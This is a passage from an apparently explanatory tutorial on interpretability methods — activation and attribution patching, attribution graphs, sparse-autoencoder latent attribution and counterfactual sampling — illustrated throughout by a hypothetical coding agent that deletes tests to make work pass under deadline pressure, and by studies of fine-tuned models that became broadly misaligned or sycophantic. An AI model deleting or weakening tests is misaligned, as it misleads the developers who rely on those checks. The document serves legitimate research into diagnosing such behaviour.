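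Liu and Chen had more success further downstream. Their test holds later neurons within the range they take in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed single neurons out of their range. On the three larger models, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural. So a patch that fails this test is suspect, but one that passes may still have worked through a hidden pathway.

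The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen applied DAS at the last token and barred it from the main directions in which natural activations vary. The danger seems greatest when an optimiser searches for any direction that works. In models with planted pathways, most of the directions that DAS found for the pronoun task used those pathways.

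### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if every patched state is natural, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation of a given kind. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another can check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

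They first listed the circuits inside the network. Several reproduced its output perfectly, and the units of a single circuit could stand for more than one set of logical steps. They then took two candidate algorithms, swapped internal values between runs, and checked whether the output changed as it should if the network implemented each algorithm. Both algorithms got a perfect score, each at several places in the network.

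Such an exhaustive search isn't possible on a large model, so a published circuit may have alternatives that nobody has looked for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. Sometimes the evidence is too limited to decide between them, which is mainly a problem for methods that only observe or predict. Sometimes the network has several routes, each sufficient for the behaviour, and patching can find any of them. More targeted interventions help with the second problem, such as removing one route and checking whether the behaviour persists.

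Whether it matters that a circuit is unique depends on its use. Any circuit that predicts a model's answers may be enough for someone who only wants to predict them, but a developer who wants to stop the coding agent from deleting tests has to know whether another circuit can also cause the deletions.

### Results that change with the prompts and settings

Zhang and Nanda found that the corrupted prompt and the output measure can determine which heads patching detects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the variation that remains when the method is fixed. They computed the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, one prompt at a time, and found that the effects varied greatly between prompts of the same kind.

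Some of this variation comes from the model itself. If a head has an effect of 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, its average effect is 1, which is wrong for every prompt. Running more prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't make the individual effects more alike. An investigator who applies the average to one incident could therefore be badly wrong, even if the average has a very narrow confidence interval.

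Circuit searches make the problem worse because they keep or drop each connection depending on whether its score passes a cutoff. A connection just above the cutoff in one sample of prompts may fall just below it in the next. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts and repeated the whole search on each. They also reworded prompts, changed the corruption and varied the settings.

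To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 score 50/150, or one third. They report that the circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change. Their searches used gradient approximations, which add errors (covered in the next section), but the effects also varied when computed exactly.

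### Where a behaviour arises and where an edit works

People often test a location by editing it. If patching suggests that a model stores a fact in layer 6, for example, they change the weights there and check whether the fact changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues argue that a successful edit doesn't show that the edit had to be there, that it was the best place, or that edits work better where the localisation evidence is stronger. They found that edits could succeed in layers where, according to the localisation method, the model didn't store the fact.

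Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on ROME, a method that can make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. ROME slightly changes the output weights of one feed-forward block so that the activation for "Eiffel Tower" produces a different output. They show that in many layers this is roughly equivalent to intervening along a single direction. As in the two-unit example, the intervention can take information that the block's original weights ignore and send it into a direction that affects the answer.

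They tested this by removing the ignored component from the equivalent direction. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. Without that component, every score was below 0.001. The edits therefore depended on a route that the original weights had not used, and gave little evidence about where the model had stored the fact.

For safety work, then, finding the cause and fixing the behaviour are separate tasks. Suppose patching shows that the coding agent's response to "This ships tonight" first appears in layer 14. A change in layer 20 might still be the most reliable way to stop the agent from deleting tests. If that change works, it is a good fix, but its success isn't evidence that the behaviour began in layer 20.

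### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

Someone who tests all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small at the usual 5% threshold should expect about seven false positives even if no head matters. The same problem arose in a 2009 brain-imaging study, in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

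*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of the model's units correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations with some success. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations but not necessarily the classifier's result, because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives. Results from a trained network should therefore be compared with those from a random network as well as with chance.

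Interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of the GPT-2 feed-forward block they were studying with random matrices, and could still find a direction that strongly changed the model's answers. The patch had a real effect, but it can't have revealed anything the block had learned. Other researchers have found plausible circuits in random networks, and have matched algorithms to such networks by using very flexible mappings. The section on naming causes returns to this problem.

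A fully random network is a weak control because it can't do the task at all. Narrower comparisons are more informative. Randomising one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned, and comparing with an early training checkpoint can show whether the result appeared before the behaviour did.

### Controls for a patching claim

Suppose patching singles out five heads in the coding agent that appear to connect "This ships tonight" with deleting the test. An investigator could take the following precautions before reporting this result.

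One control is to patch in both directions, noising the five heads in runs with the deadline and denoising them in runs with the neutral sentence. If only denoising changes how often the agent deletes tests, a backup component may be compensating for the noised heads.

One control is to remove parts together. Five heads have 31 possible combinations, few enough to test them all. Any later head whose contribution grows when the five are missing is also worth including, since it may be a backup.

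An investigator who suspects five heads should compare the effect of patching them with the effect of patching many random sets of five from the same layers. If the suspected heads have a larger effect than each of 19 random sets, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 20, provided that the investigator chose them using other data. For a learned direction, the essential comparison is with patching the whole state at the same place.

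Testing on held-out prompts guards against overfitting. A search picks the heads with the largest measured effects, and some of those effects will be large partly by chance, an advantage that disappears on new prompts. The new prompts should differ in wording and task as well as in names, or a head that responds to one template may still pass. This control can still miss a hidden pathway, because the pathway's effect can generalise to new prompts. Makelov and colleagues always tested their directions on new names, places and templates, and the misleading direction still worked.

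Patching results should be reported with uncertainty intervals. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the data and rerunning the whole analysis, including the choice of heads. If the data are 16 sampled answers to each of nine prompts, the investigator should resample prompts, because the 144 answers are not independent. The report should also say how often each head reappears. A head selected in 95 of 100 resamples deserves more trust than one selected in 55, even if both are in the final circuit.

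## Gradient approximations to patching, and attribution graphs

Each patch requires a separate run of the model, and the controls in the last section multiply the number of patches. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand runs per second, patching each activation once would take a month for only one pair of prompts. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, using a method Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*.

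### One slope for each patch

Suppose M(a) is the output measure, such as a logit difference, when one activation has the value a and the rest of the network computes as usual. A patch changes a to a + δ, where δ is the difference between that activation's values in the two runs. By Taylor's theorem, the effect of the patch is

M(a + δ) − M(a) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where g is the gradient of M at a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as a moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

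estimated effect = g · δ.

This amounts to gradient times input for an internal activation, with the other run as the baseline. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than exact patching when applied to every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

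The estimate depends on which run supplies the gradient. In the two-unit model, the output is min(1, *a* + *b*). In the clean run both units are 1, so the sum is 2 and the slope is 0. The estimate for *a* is therefore 0 × (0 − 1) = 0. In the corrupted run both units are 0 and the slope is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1.

| Patch | Gradient taken at | Estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
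| Noising *a* | Clean run | 0 | 0 |
| Noising *a* and *b* | Clean run | 0 | −1 |
| Denoising *a* | Corrupted run | +1 | +1 |
| Denoising *a* and *b* | Corrupted run | +2 | +1 |

Both estimates for *a* are correct. The 0 predicts what happens when *a* alone loses its cue, and the 1 predicts what happens when *a* alone gains it. The estimates for the pair are wrong because the estimate for several parts in one layer is always the sum of their separate estimates. Attribution patching therefore can't reveal that two parts back each other up, and an investigator who took gradients only at the clean run would miss both causes.

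The single-unit estimates are exact here because the output changes at a constant rate along each patch. They would be wrong if the rate changed along the way, as it does for x².

### Where the estimate breaks down

Nanda compared gradient estimates with exact patches in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads, but poorly for the residual stream (the running sum of layer outputs) and the first feed-forward block. Patching the residual stream is a large change, and the model also rescales the stream by its size, which a linear approximation captures poorly. The first feed-forward block seems to act as an extension of the embedding. Since there are only about 50,000 possible tokens, there is little reason to expect the network to behave smoothly between them.

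Kramár and colleagues looked for cases where attribution patching gives a near-zero score to a part of the model with a large effect, and found two common causes. One is saturation in attention. A head uses a softmax to divide its attention among earlier tokens. When one token already gets nearly all of the attention, the slope of the softmax is close to 0, so the score is too, even though the full patch might redirect the head to another token.

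The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Their improved method, AtP\*, addresses each problem. When the patch changes an attention head's queries or keys, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's gradient set to zero, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. An accidental cancellation is unlikely to occur in all of these passes.

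Kramár and colleagues tested how many runs it takes to find the parts of a model with the largest effects, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat every other search method they tried, and AtP\* found some large effects that the plain version missed. But they measured only how well the methods ranked the effects, so their results don't show how close the estimated sizes are to the true ones.

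An estimate can also be large where the exact effect is small. Nanda noticed this for heads that have backups. The backups compensate over the full step from one run to the other, but the slope at the starting point may not reflect this compensation. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, since the estimate may draw attention to a head that self-repair hides from exact patching.

### Corrections and their errors

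We can correct the estimate by adding the second term of Taylor's formula. For x² and a step from 3 to 0, the first-order estimate is −18. The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × (−3)² = 9, which gives the exact effect, −9. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show how to compute this term in a large network with one extra backward pass for each part, without writing out the matrix H. For large patches, they split the step into several smaller ones and correct each.

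Integrated gradients can also replace the single slope with the average slope along the path between the two runs. Researchers use this both for parts of the network and for the connections between them, called edges. Earlier, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy estimated the importance of every edge from plain gradients and removed the least important ones to find a circuit. The averaged version takes one backward pass for each point sampled on the path.

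Zhang and Wang compared the methods on the five parts with the largest exact effects in each task. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
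| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

In Pythia-410M the one-step correction more than doubled the error, because the patch was so large that the correction overshot. On factual recall, no method brought the error below 40% in either Gemma model, and the lowest error in any model tested was 32%. A one-step correction also can't help on a plateau, where the slope and the second derivative are both 0. The integrated gradients results in the table are for attention heads, so they don't show how accurate edge scores are. Zhang and Wang point out that a method can do well on edges and badly on individual parts.

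Errors of this size can change which heads an investigator looks at. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest exact effect on the indirect object task, but attribution patching ranks it 27th. The second-order correction moves it to 12th. Zhang and Wang suggest treating a second-order term that is large relative to the estimate as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, their cutoff flagged 40% of the parts, including 89% of those whose error exceeded half the true effect. Only 36% of the flagged parts had errors that large, so a warning is little more than a reason to run the exact patch.

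*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the signal travels backwards. It treats attention weights and the scaling factor as constants, and replaces gradients with coefficients designed to keep the total credit the same from layer to layer. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the scores are the right size, since scores that were all three times too large would still correlate perfectly.

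### A robot model in which the estimates failed

Results from one model may not carry over to another, even on the same tasks. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, reversing "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then used gradients from the corrupted run to estimate how restoring each layer's original activations would change the error in the predicted movements. They also ran the exact patches for some layers.

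The estimates and the exact effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 in the model GR00T N1.7, but 0.089 in the other model, π0.5 (*p* = 0.49). If the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as the one in π0.5 would occur by chance about half the time.

The largest discrepancies in π0.5 came from reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were negative and at least 38 times as large in magnitude. An investigator relying on the estimates would have missed these layers. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, but the Pearson correlation hardly changed, so they were not the only problem.

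Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output. The two models differ in how they feed language into the part that plans movements, but they also differ in other respects, so the study doesn't show which difference matters. Good agreement between estimates and exact patches in GPT-2 therefore doesn't guarantee good agreement in the coding agent. An investigator would have to compare the two in the agent's own model, on prompts like those in the incident.

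### Learned features behind misaligned completions

Heads and neurons often take part in many unrelated computations, so a score for one of them is hard to interpret. Researchers can instead score the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of learned directions (the latents), with only a few active at a time. OpenAI typically uses two million latents, far too many to test one by one.

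OpenAI's earlier approach compared a model before and after the training that made it misbehave, and selected the latents whose activations changed most. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) give two reasons to look for a better method: the latents that change most may not cause the behaviour, and the approach needs two closely related models.

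Their new method needs only the misbehaving model. They sampled it repeatedly on the same prompt until they had one completion with the bad behaviour and one without. For each completion, they estimated how much less likely it would become if a latent's contribution to the prompt's activations took its average value. With the latent's direction **d**, the activation **a** at one token, the average activation **ā**, and the gradient **g** of the completion's loss (the negative logarithm of its probability), the score is

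−(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**).

Suppose the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit along **d**, and the activation is 3 units above average. The score is 0.6, which predicts that removing the excess would multiply the completion's probability by about 0.55. If the same latent scores 0.1 for the good completion, the difference is 0.5. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these scores over the tokens of each prompt, averaged the differences over many pairs, and kept the 100 latents with the largest average differences.

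They tried this with 35 pairs of completions on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They checked each selected latent by steering with it. They subtracted its direction from the misbehaving model's activations or added it to those of a separate, well-behaved model, sampled new completions, and had GPT-5 grade them.

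In both cases, many of the 100 latents changed the behaviour in the expected direction. More of them did so than among the 100 latents the old method selected, and the average change was larger. Of all the latents tested, the same one had the largest effect in both cases. Adding it to the well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable validation by 40% in the second. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. A later section discusses how to test such labels.

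The steering results are good evidence that the method finds latents that can change the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because steering is a different intervention from the one the scores predict. Each score estimates how the probability of one existing completion would change if a latent were removed from the activations on its prompt. A direct test would remove the latent and recompute that probability. Adding the latent to another model shows that it can cause the behaviour there, but not that it did so in the original completion.

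It also isn't clear how much of the improvement over the old method comes from using gradients instead of activations, because the old ranking used two models and the new one uses two completions of the same model.

### Attribution graphs

A list of latents doesn't show how they influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) addresses this with attribution graphs for single prompts. Anthropic researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates a model's feed-forward blocks but computes with sparse, more interpretable features. Each feature reads the running sum at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model. The researchers tested this approach on an 18-layer language model.

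The replacement is imperfect. The largest one predicted the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms, each of which is the difference between a real block's output on that prompt and the transcoder's. They also fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values from the original run, which makes the interactions between features linear, according to *Paper of the Day*, another summary.

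In a linear network, g · δ is exact, so the attributions have none of the approximation error described above. The graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another in the adjusted replacement, rather than in the original model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps the original model took.

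The adjusted replacement reproduces the original's output on the prompt only because the error terms make up any difference. Suppose the original computes min(1, *a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are cues that always occurred together in the transcoder's training data. The transcoder might learn a single feature that reads *a* and outputs 0.9 × *a*. When both cues equal 1, the feature gives 0.9 and the error term supplies the remaining 0.1. The graph shows a strong edge from *a* and none from *b*. According to the graph, removing *a* would lower the output to 0.1, but in the original model the output would stay at 1.

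An attribution graph with fixed attention patterns shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. This gap is harder to notice than large error terms, which at least show that something is missing. In the indirect object circuit, four heads change where the name movers attend, steering them away from the repeated name. With attention fixed, the graph has no edge for that step, although the step determines the answer. If "This ships tonight" made the coding agent attend less to the user's other instructions, the graph could omit that influence too.

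An investigator has to test a graph on the original model before using it to support a claim about that model. The library *circuit-tracer* lets users set features to chosen values and observe the output, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests with models of up to 14 billion parameters. To test an edge, an investigator can suppress a feature, add the resulting change to the original model's activations, and compare the later features and the output with the graph's predictions. The model should recompute its attention patterns in at least one version of the test. If they stay fixed, the test can confirm the graph's edges but can't detect effects that act through changes in those patterns.

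A successful test supports the edges it covers. In the example with *a* and *b*, suppressing the feature in the original model would expose the mistake. Suppressing features that the graph shows as unimportant is also worthwhile, because a graph can omit real causes as well as include false ones.

### Running the predicted intervention

A score from any of these methods predicts the effect of an intervention, and becomes evidence about the model when someone runs that intervention. If attribution patching gives one of the coding agent's heads a score of −2 for noising, the investigator should noise that head and measure the same output on the same prompts. A measured effect of −1.8 supports a claim about the patch, subject to the limits described in the last two sections. If nobody runs the patch, the report should call −2 a predicted effect.

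Kramár and colleagues recommend running exact patches in order from largest to smallest estimated effect. This soon exposes false positives, but it won't find a part whose score is wrongly near zero. To check for such parts, they patch many random groups of the remaining parts and compare the groups that contain a given part with those that don't. If the effects of different parts roughly add up, this comparison puts an upper limit on the size of any missed effect, at a chosen level of confidence.

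The errors of the top-ranked parts are also a poor guide to the errors of the rest. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured 256 exact effects in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B. They took some of these measurements on a sample of neurons with both high and low scores, then shifted every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to check only the top-ranked neurons. When they based the shift on top-ranked neurons instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

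Zhang and colleagues also measured the error in each attention head's estimate on some prompts, and used it to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on new ones. This reduced the error on factual recall by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but increased the error on the indirect object task by 52% in one of them. They think sampling bias may have caused the increase, because they had measured heads in order of their scores.

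## Counterfactual claims about a single output

An incident report usually concerns one run. Its readers want to know, for example, whether a coding agent would still have deleted a test if one sentence or one activation had been different. But patching studies mostly report averages over many prompts, and researchers disagree about whether patching can support a claim about a single case.

### The argument that patching is not enough

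Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching gives interventional evidence only. A counterfactual claim also needs a structural model, meaning equations for how each variable depends on the others and on outside factors. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what it would have written if layer 5 had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's recipe for answering has three steps:

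1. *Abduction.* Infer from the observed run which outside factors were at work.
2. *Action.* Set the activation at layer 5 to its Colosseum value.
3. *Prediction.* Compute the output while keeping those outside factors the same.

According to Joshi and colleagues, standard patching performs the action step of a counterfactual but lacks the model needed for the abduction and prediction steps. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

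For a single forward pass, however, the missing steps are easy. The outside factors are the prompt and the weights, which an investigator with access to the model has, and the network's own code serves as the structural model. Rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with one activation changed therefore gives the logits that the original pass would have produced with that change. Mueller also thinks that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks, because researchers control the whole computation. Joshi and colleagues partly concede this. In their refusal example, they accept the claim that an intervention would have caused the model to refuse on one forward pass, and they list the question of when patching and counterfactuals coincide as open.

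So the argument seems too strong when applied to the logits of a single forward pass. Patching studies average such single-pass counterfactuals, and researchers could publish the individual values too.

The argument does apply to claims that go further. Most incidents involve sampled text, and often nobody stored the random numbers used to generate it. An agent's run also includes replies from programs and websites, which the weights don't determine. And a claim about a concept such as urgency, rather than about particular activations, needs a rule that connects the concept to activations (the subject of the next section).

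### When nobody kept the random numbers

If an intervention on one activation lowers the agent's deletion rate from 40% to 30%, the probability that it would have prevented a given deletion (the probability of necessity) is between 25% and 100%, as noted in the first section.

To see why, suppose each possible set of random numbers fixes two outcomes, one with the intervention and one without. The table shows two ways 100 equally likely sets could be divided according to their pair of outcomes.

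| Outcome with the same random numbers | Intervention never causes a deletion | Intervention prevents every original deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the test either way | 30 | 0 |
| Deletes it only without the intervention | 10 | 40 |
| Deletes it only with the intervention | 0 | 30 |
| Never deletes it | 60 | 30 |

Both columns have 40 deletions without the intervention and 30 with it. But the intervention prevents 10 of the 40 original deletions in one column and all 40 in the other. Collecting more samples can't distinguish the columns, because each sample shows only one of its two outcomes.

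If *r* is the rate without the intervention and *s* the rate with it, the lower limit is (*r* − *s*)/*r*, as before. The upper limit is

the smaller of 1 and (1 − *s*)/*r*.

Tian and Pearl show that the lower limit is the correct answer if the intervention never produces the outcome in a case where it would not otherwise have occurred, an assumption they call monotonicity. They complain that people who use the figure to attribute cases of disease rarely state this assumption. It is doubtful for a language model, because a changed activation can change a word early in the answer, and the new wording can lead to a deletion in a run that would have gone well.

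A better way to narrow the range is to use more information about the run. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, and the agent deletes tests only on hard tasks, doing so in 80% of samples without the intervention and 60% with it. The overall rates are still 40% and 30%. But the run under investigation must have involved a hard task, so the limits for hard tasks apply, which are 25% and 50%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows more generally how partial knowledge of the causal structure can tighten such limits.

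The most relevant rates come from the incident's own transcript. Suppose an investigator restarts the agent many times from just before the deletion. If the agent deletes the test in 95% of continuations without the intervention and 5% with it, the lower limit is about 95%. Investigators of the 2026 Claude incidents also resampled from recorded transcripts, as a later section describes.

These limits depend on the true rates, which we can only estimate from samples. With 100 samples in each condition, a drop from 40% to 30% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the lower limit could be 0. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) studies how many samples such estimates need. Larger drops are more informative. In Haseeb and Tahir's financial model, the rate fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. If the measured rates are exact, replacing the five heads would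 have prevented at least 75% of the misaligned answers. At the lower end of their interval for the drop, that minimum is about 51%.

### Rerunning with the same random numbers

If the developer stores the random numbers, an investigator can rerun the sampler as well as the network. The Gumbel-max trick is one way to set this up. For every token in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's logit, then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, and all the randomness comes from numbers that the software can save.

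Suppose the agent is choosing between "delete", with a logit of 1.0, and "repair", with a logit of 1.4. The probability of "delete" is about 40%. An intervention lowers its logit to 0.55 and its probability to about 30%. The effect on a particular run depends on the random numbers:

| Random number for "delete" | Random number for "repair" | Totals without intervention | Totals with intervention |
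|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 and 1.7: deletes | 1.45 and 1.7: repairs |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.5 and 1.7: deletes | 2.05 and 1.7: deletes |

The intervention would have prevented the deletion in one run but not in the other.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes far less space than saving a random number for every word in the vocabulary. Reusing the original seed isn't enough when the model resumes partway through a text, because tokens would then get different random numbers than they did originally.

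Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a sad story about a Captain Lyra. Chatzi and colleagues then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and had the model write the rest again. The new story diverged after a few words when the model sampled with new random numbers. When it reused the random numbers from the original story, the text followed the original for longer but then took a different turn and ended happily. The name therefore affected the plot of this story, which comparing two independently sampled stories could not have shown. In a larger test based on 2,000 questions, reusing the random numbers also kept the new answers closer to the originals.

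Even when nobody saved the random numbers used in sampling, the text contains some information about them. At each step, the chosen token's total (the model's score plus the random number) must have been higher than every other token's. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses this to draw random numbers that fit the observed text, then runs the altered model with them. Many sets of numbers fit, so the result for a single output is a probability rather than a definite answer.

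One experiment applied this to GPT2-XL after a weight edit meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. It used 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the museum in Paris. In the edited model's counterfactual versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Unrelated details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

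### The answer depends on the sampler

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can predict the same result for every intervention but different counterfactuals. Samplers are a simple example. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of "delete" from 60% to 30% and raises that of "repair" from 40% to 70%. If the sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick, the intervention would have prevented exactly half of the deletions.

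Another sampler might list the tokens from most to least probable and draw one number between 0 and 1. Without the intervention, "delete" comes first, and any number below 0.6 selects it. With the intervention, "repair" comes first, and any number below 0.7 selects it. Every number that would have selected "delete" now selects "repair", so the intervention would have prevented every deletion. The output rates can't show this, because they are the same for both samplers.

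The Gumbel-max trick gives the lower figure because of counterfactual stability, which means it switches from the original token to another only if the original has become less likely relative to that other token. Chatzi and colleagues find this property appealing, but they cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that whether it is appropriate depends on the application. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice mainly by pointing to its long use in models of human decisions.

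In an actual incident, the system used a particular sampler. A developer who logged the random number generator's states can work out what that system would have done, though the answer may depend on a detail as trivial as the order of a list. An investigator who infers the random numbers by assuming a sampler should report that assumption with the result. Bounds on the probability of necessity are less precise, but they hold for any sampler.

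### Agents and their surroundings

Fixing the random numbers is less useful for long agent runs. Each saved number is tied to a position in the text, so one extra word in the altered run shifts every later number to a different part of the sentence, and fixing the numbers then does little to keep the two runs comparable.

The same token can also mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Gumbel counterfactuals make option 2 more likely because the agent picked it before, even though that choice was cautious.

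Pona and colleagues instead classify each action by its meaning, here as cautious or courageous. They infer what they can at that level from the observed choice, then work out which actions fit the new scene. In their tests on text games, short biographies and online comments, this kept the meaning of the original and counterfactual actions more consistent than fixing the noise for each token. But someone has to choose the categories. For the coding agent, the categories "deletes the test" and "makes the test pass dishonestly" would give different counterfactuals, because an agent that didn't delete the test might have rewritten it to accept any answer.

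The agent's surroundings are a further problem. Pona and colleagues describe each step with two equations:

action = *f*(state, agent's noise)

next state = *g*(state, action, environment's noise).

Saving the agent's random numbers controls only for the randomness in its actions. If the agent worked on a copy of a program in an isolated test machine, an investigator can restore the machine and see how it responds to a different command. An investigator can't restore a live website run by someone else, so they don't know how it would have responded to a command the agent never sent. A claim about the agent's next action is then easier to defend than a claim about how the whole run would have ended.

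### Causes that fail the "but for" test

Under Hume's definition of a cause, which lawyers call the "but for" test, the outcome would not have happened but for the cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases. Neither unit in the two-unit model passes this test, and better data would not change that, because we can already rerun the model perfectly.

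Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causation, meaning causation in a particular case, to handle such examples. The original version of their definition lets us test one candidate cause after changing other parts of the situation. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) applies it to a forest fire started by two matches, either of which would have been enough. If one match had not been lit, the fire would have depended on the other, so each match counts as a cause. Likewise, *a* is a cause of the misbehaviour because the output depends on *a* once *b* is set to 0.

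Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened the rule. We may now freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. A set of events is a cause if three conditions hold:

- The events and the outcome both happened.
- Changing the events would have removed the outcome, perhaps with some other variables frozen at their actual values.
- No smaller set of events meets these conditions.

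Without the last condition, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire. In the two-unit model, *b* was 1, and holding it at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever value *a* takes. Neither unit alone is a cause, but *a* and *b* together are, and each is part of that cause.

Halpern knows of no way to prove any such definition right, and thinks we can only show that it is useful. Here both versions avoid the conclusion that neither unit matters. The modified version seems more useful to a developer, because the joint cause is also the smallest set of units whose change would have stopped the misbehaviour.

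Researchers also use these definitions to measure responsibility. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) assigns a responsibility of 1/2 to each part of the joint cause when either part would have been enough, the same number as its Shapley value. But if both parts are necessary, each has a responsibility of 1, because changing either one alone stops the misbehaviour, while the Shapley values stay at 0.5.

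### Backups that never had to act

In another version of the Suzy and Billy story, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Suzy's throw fails the "but for" test, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, yet most people would say Suzy broke it.

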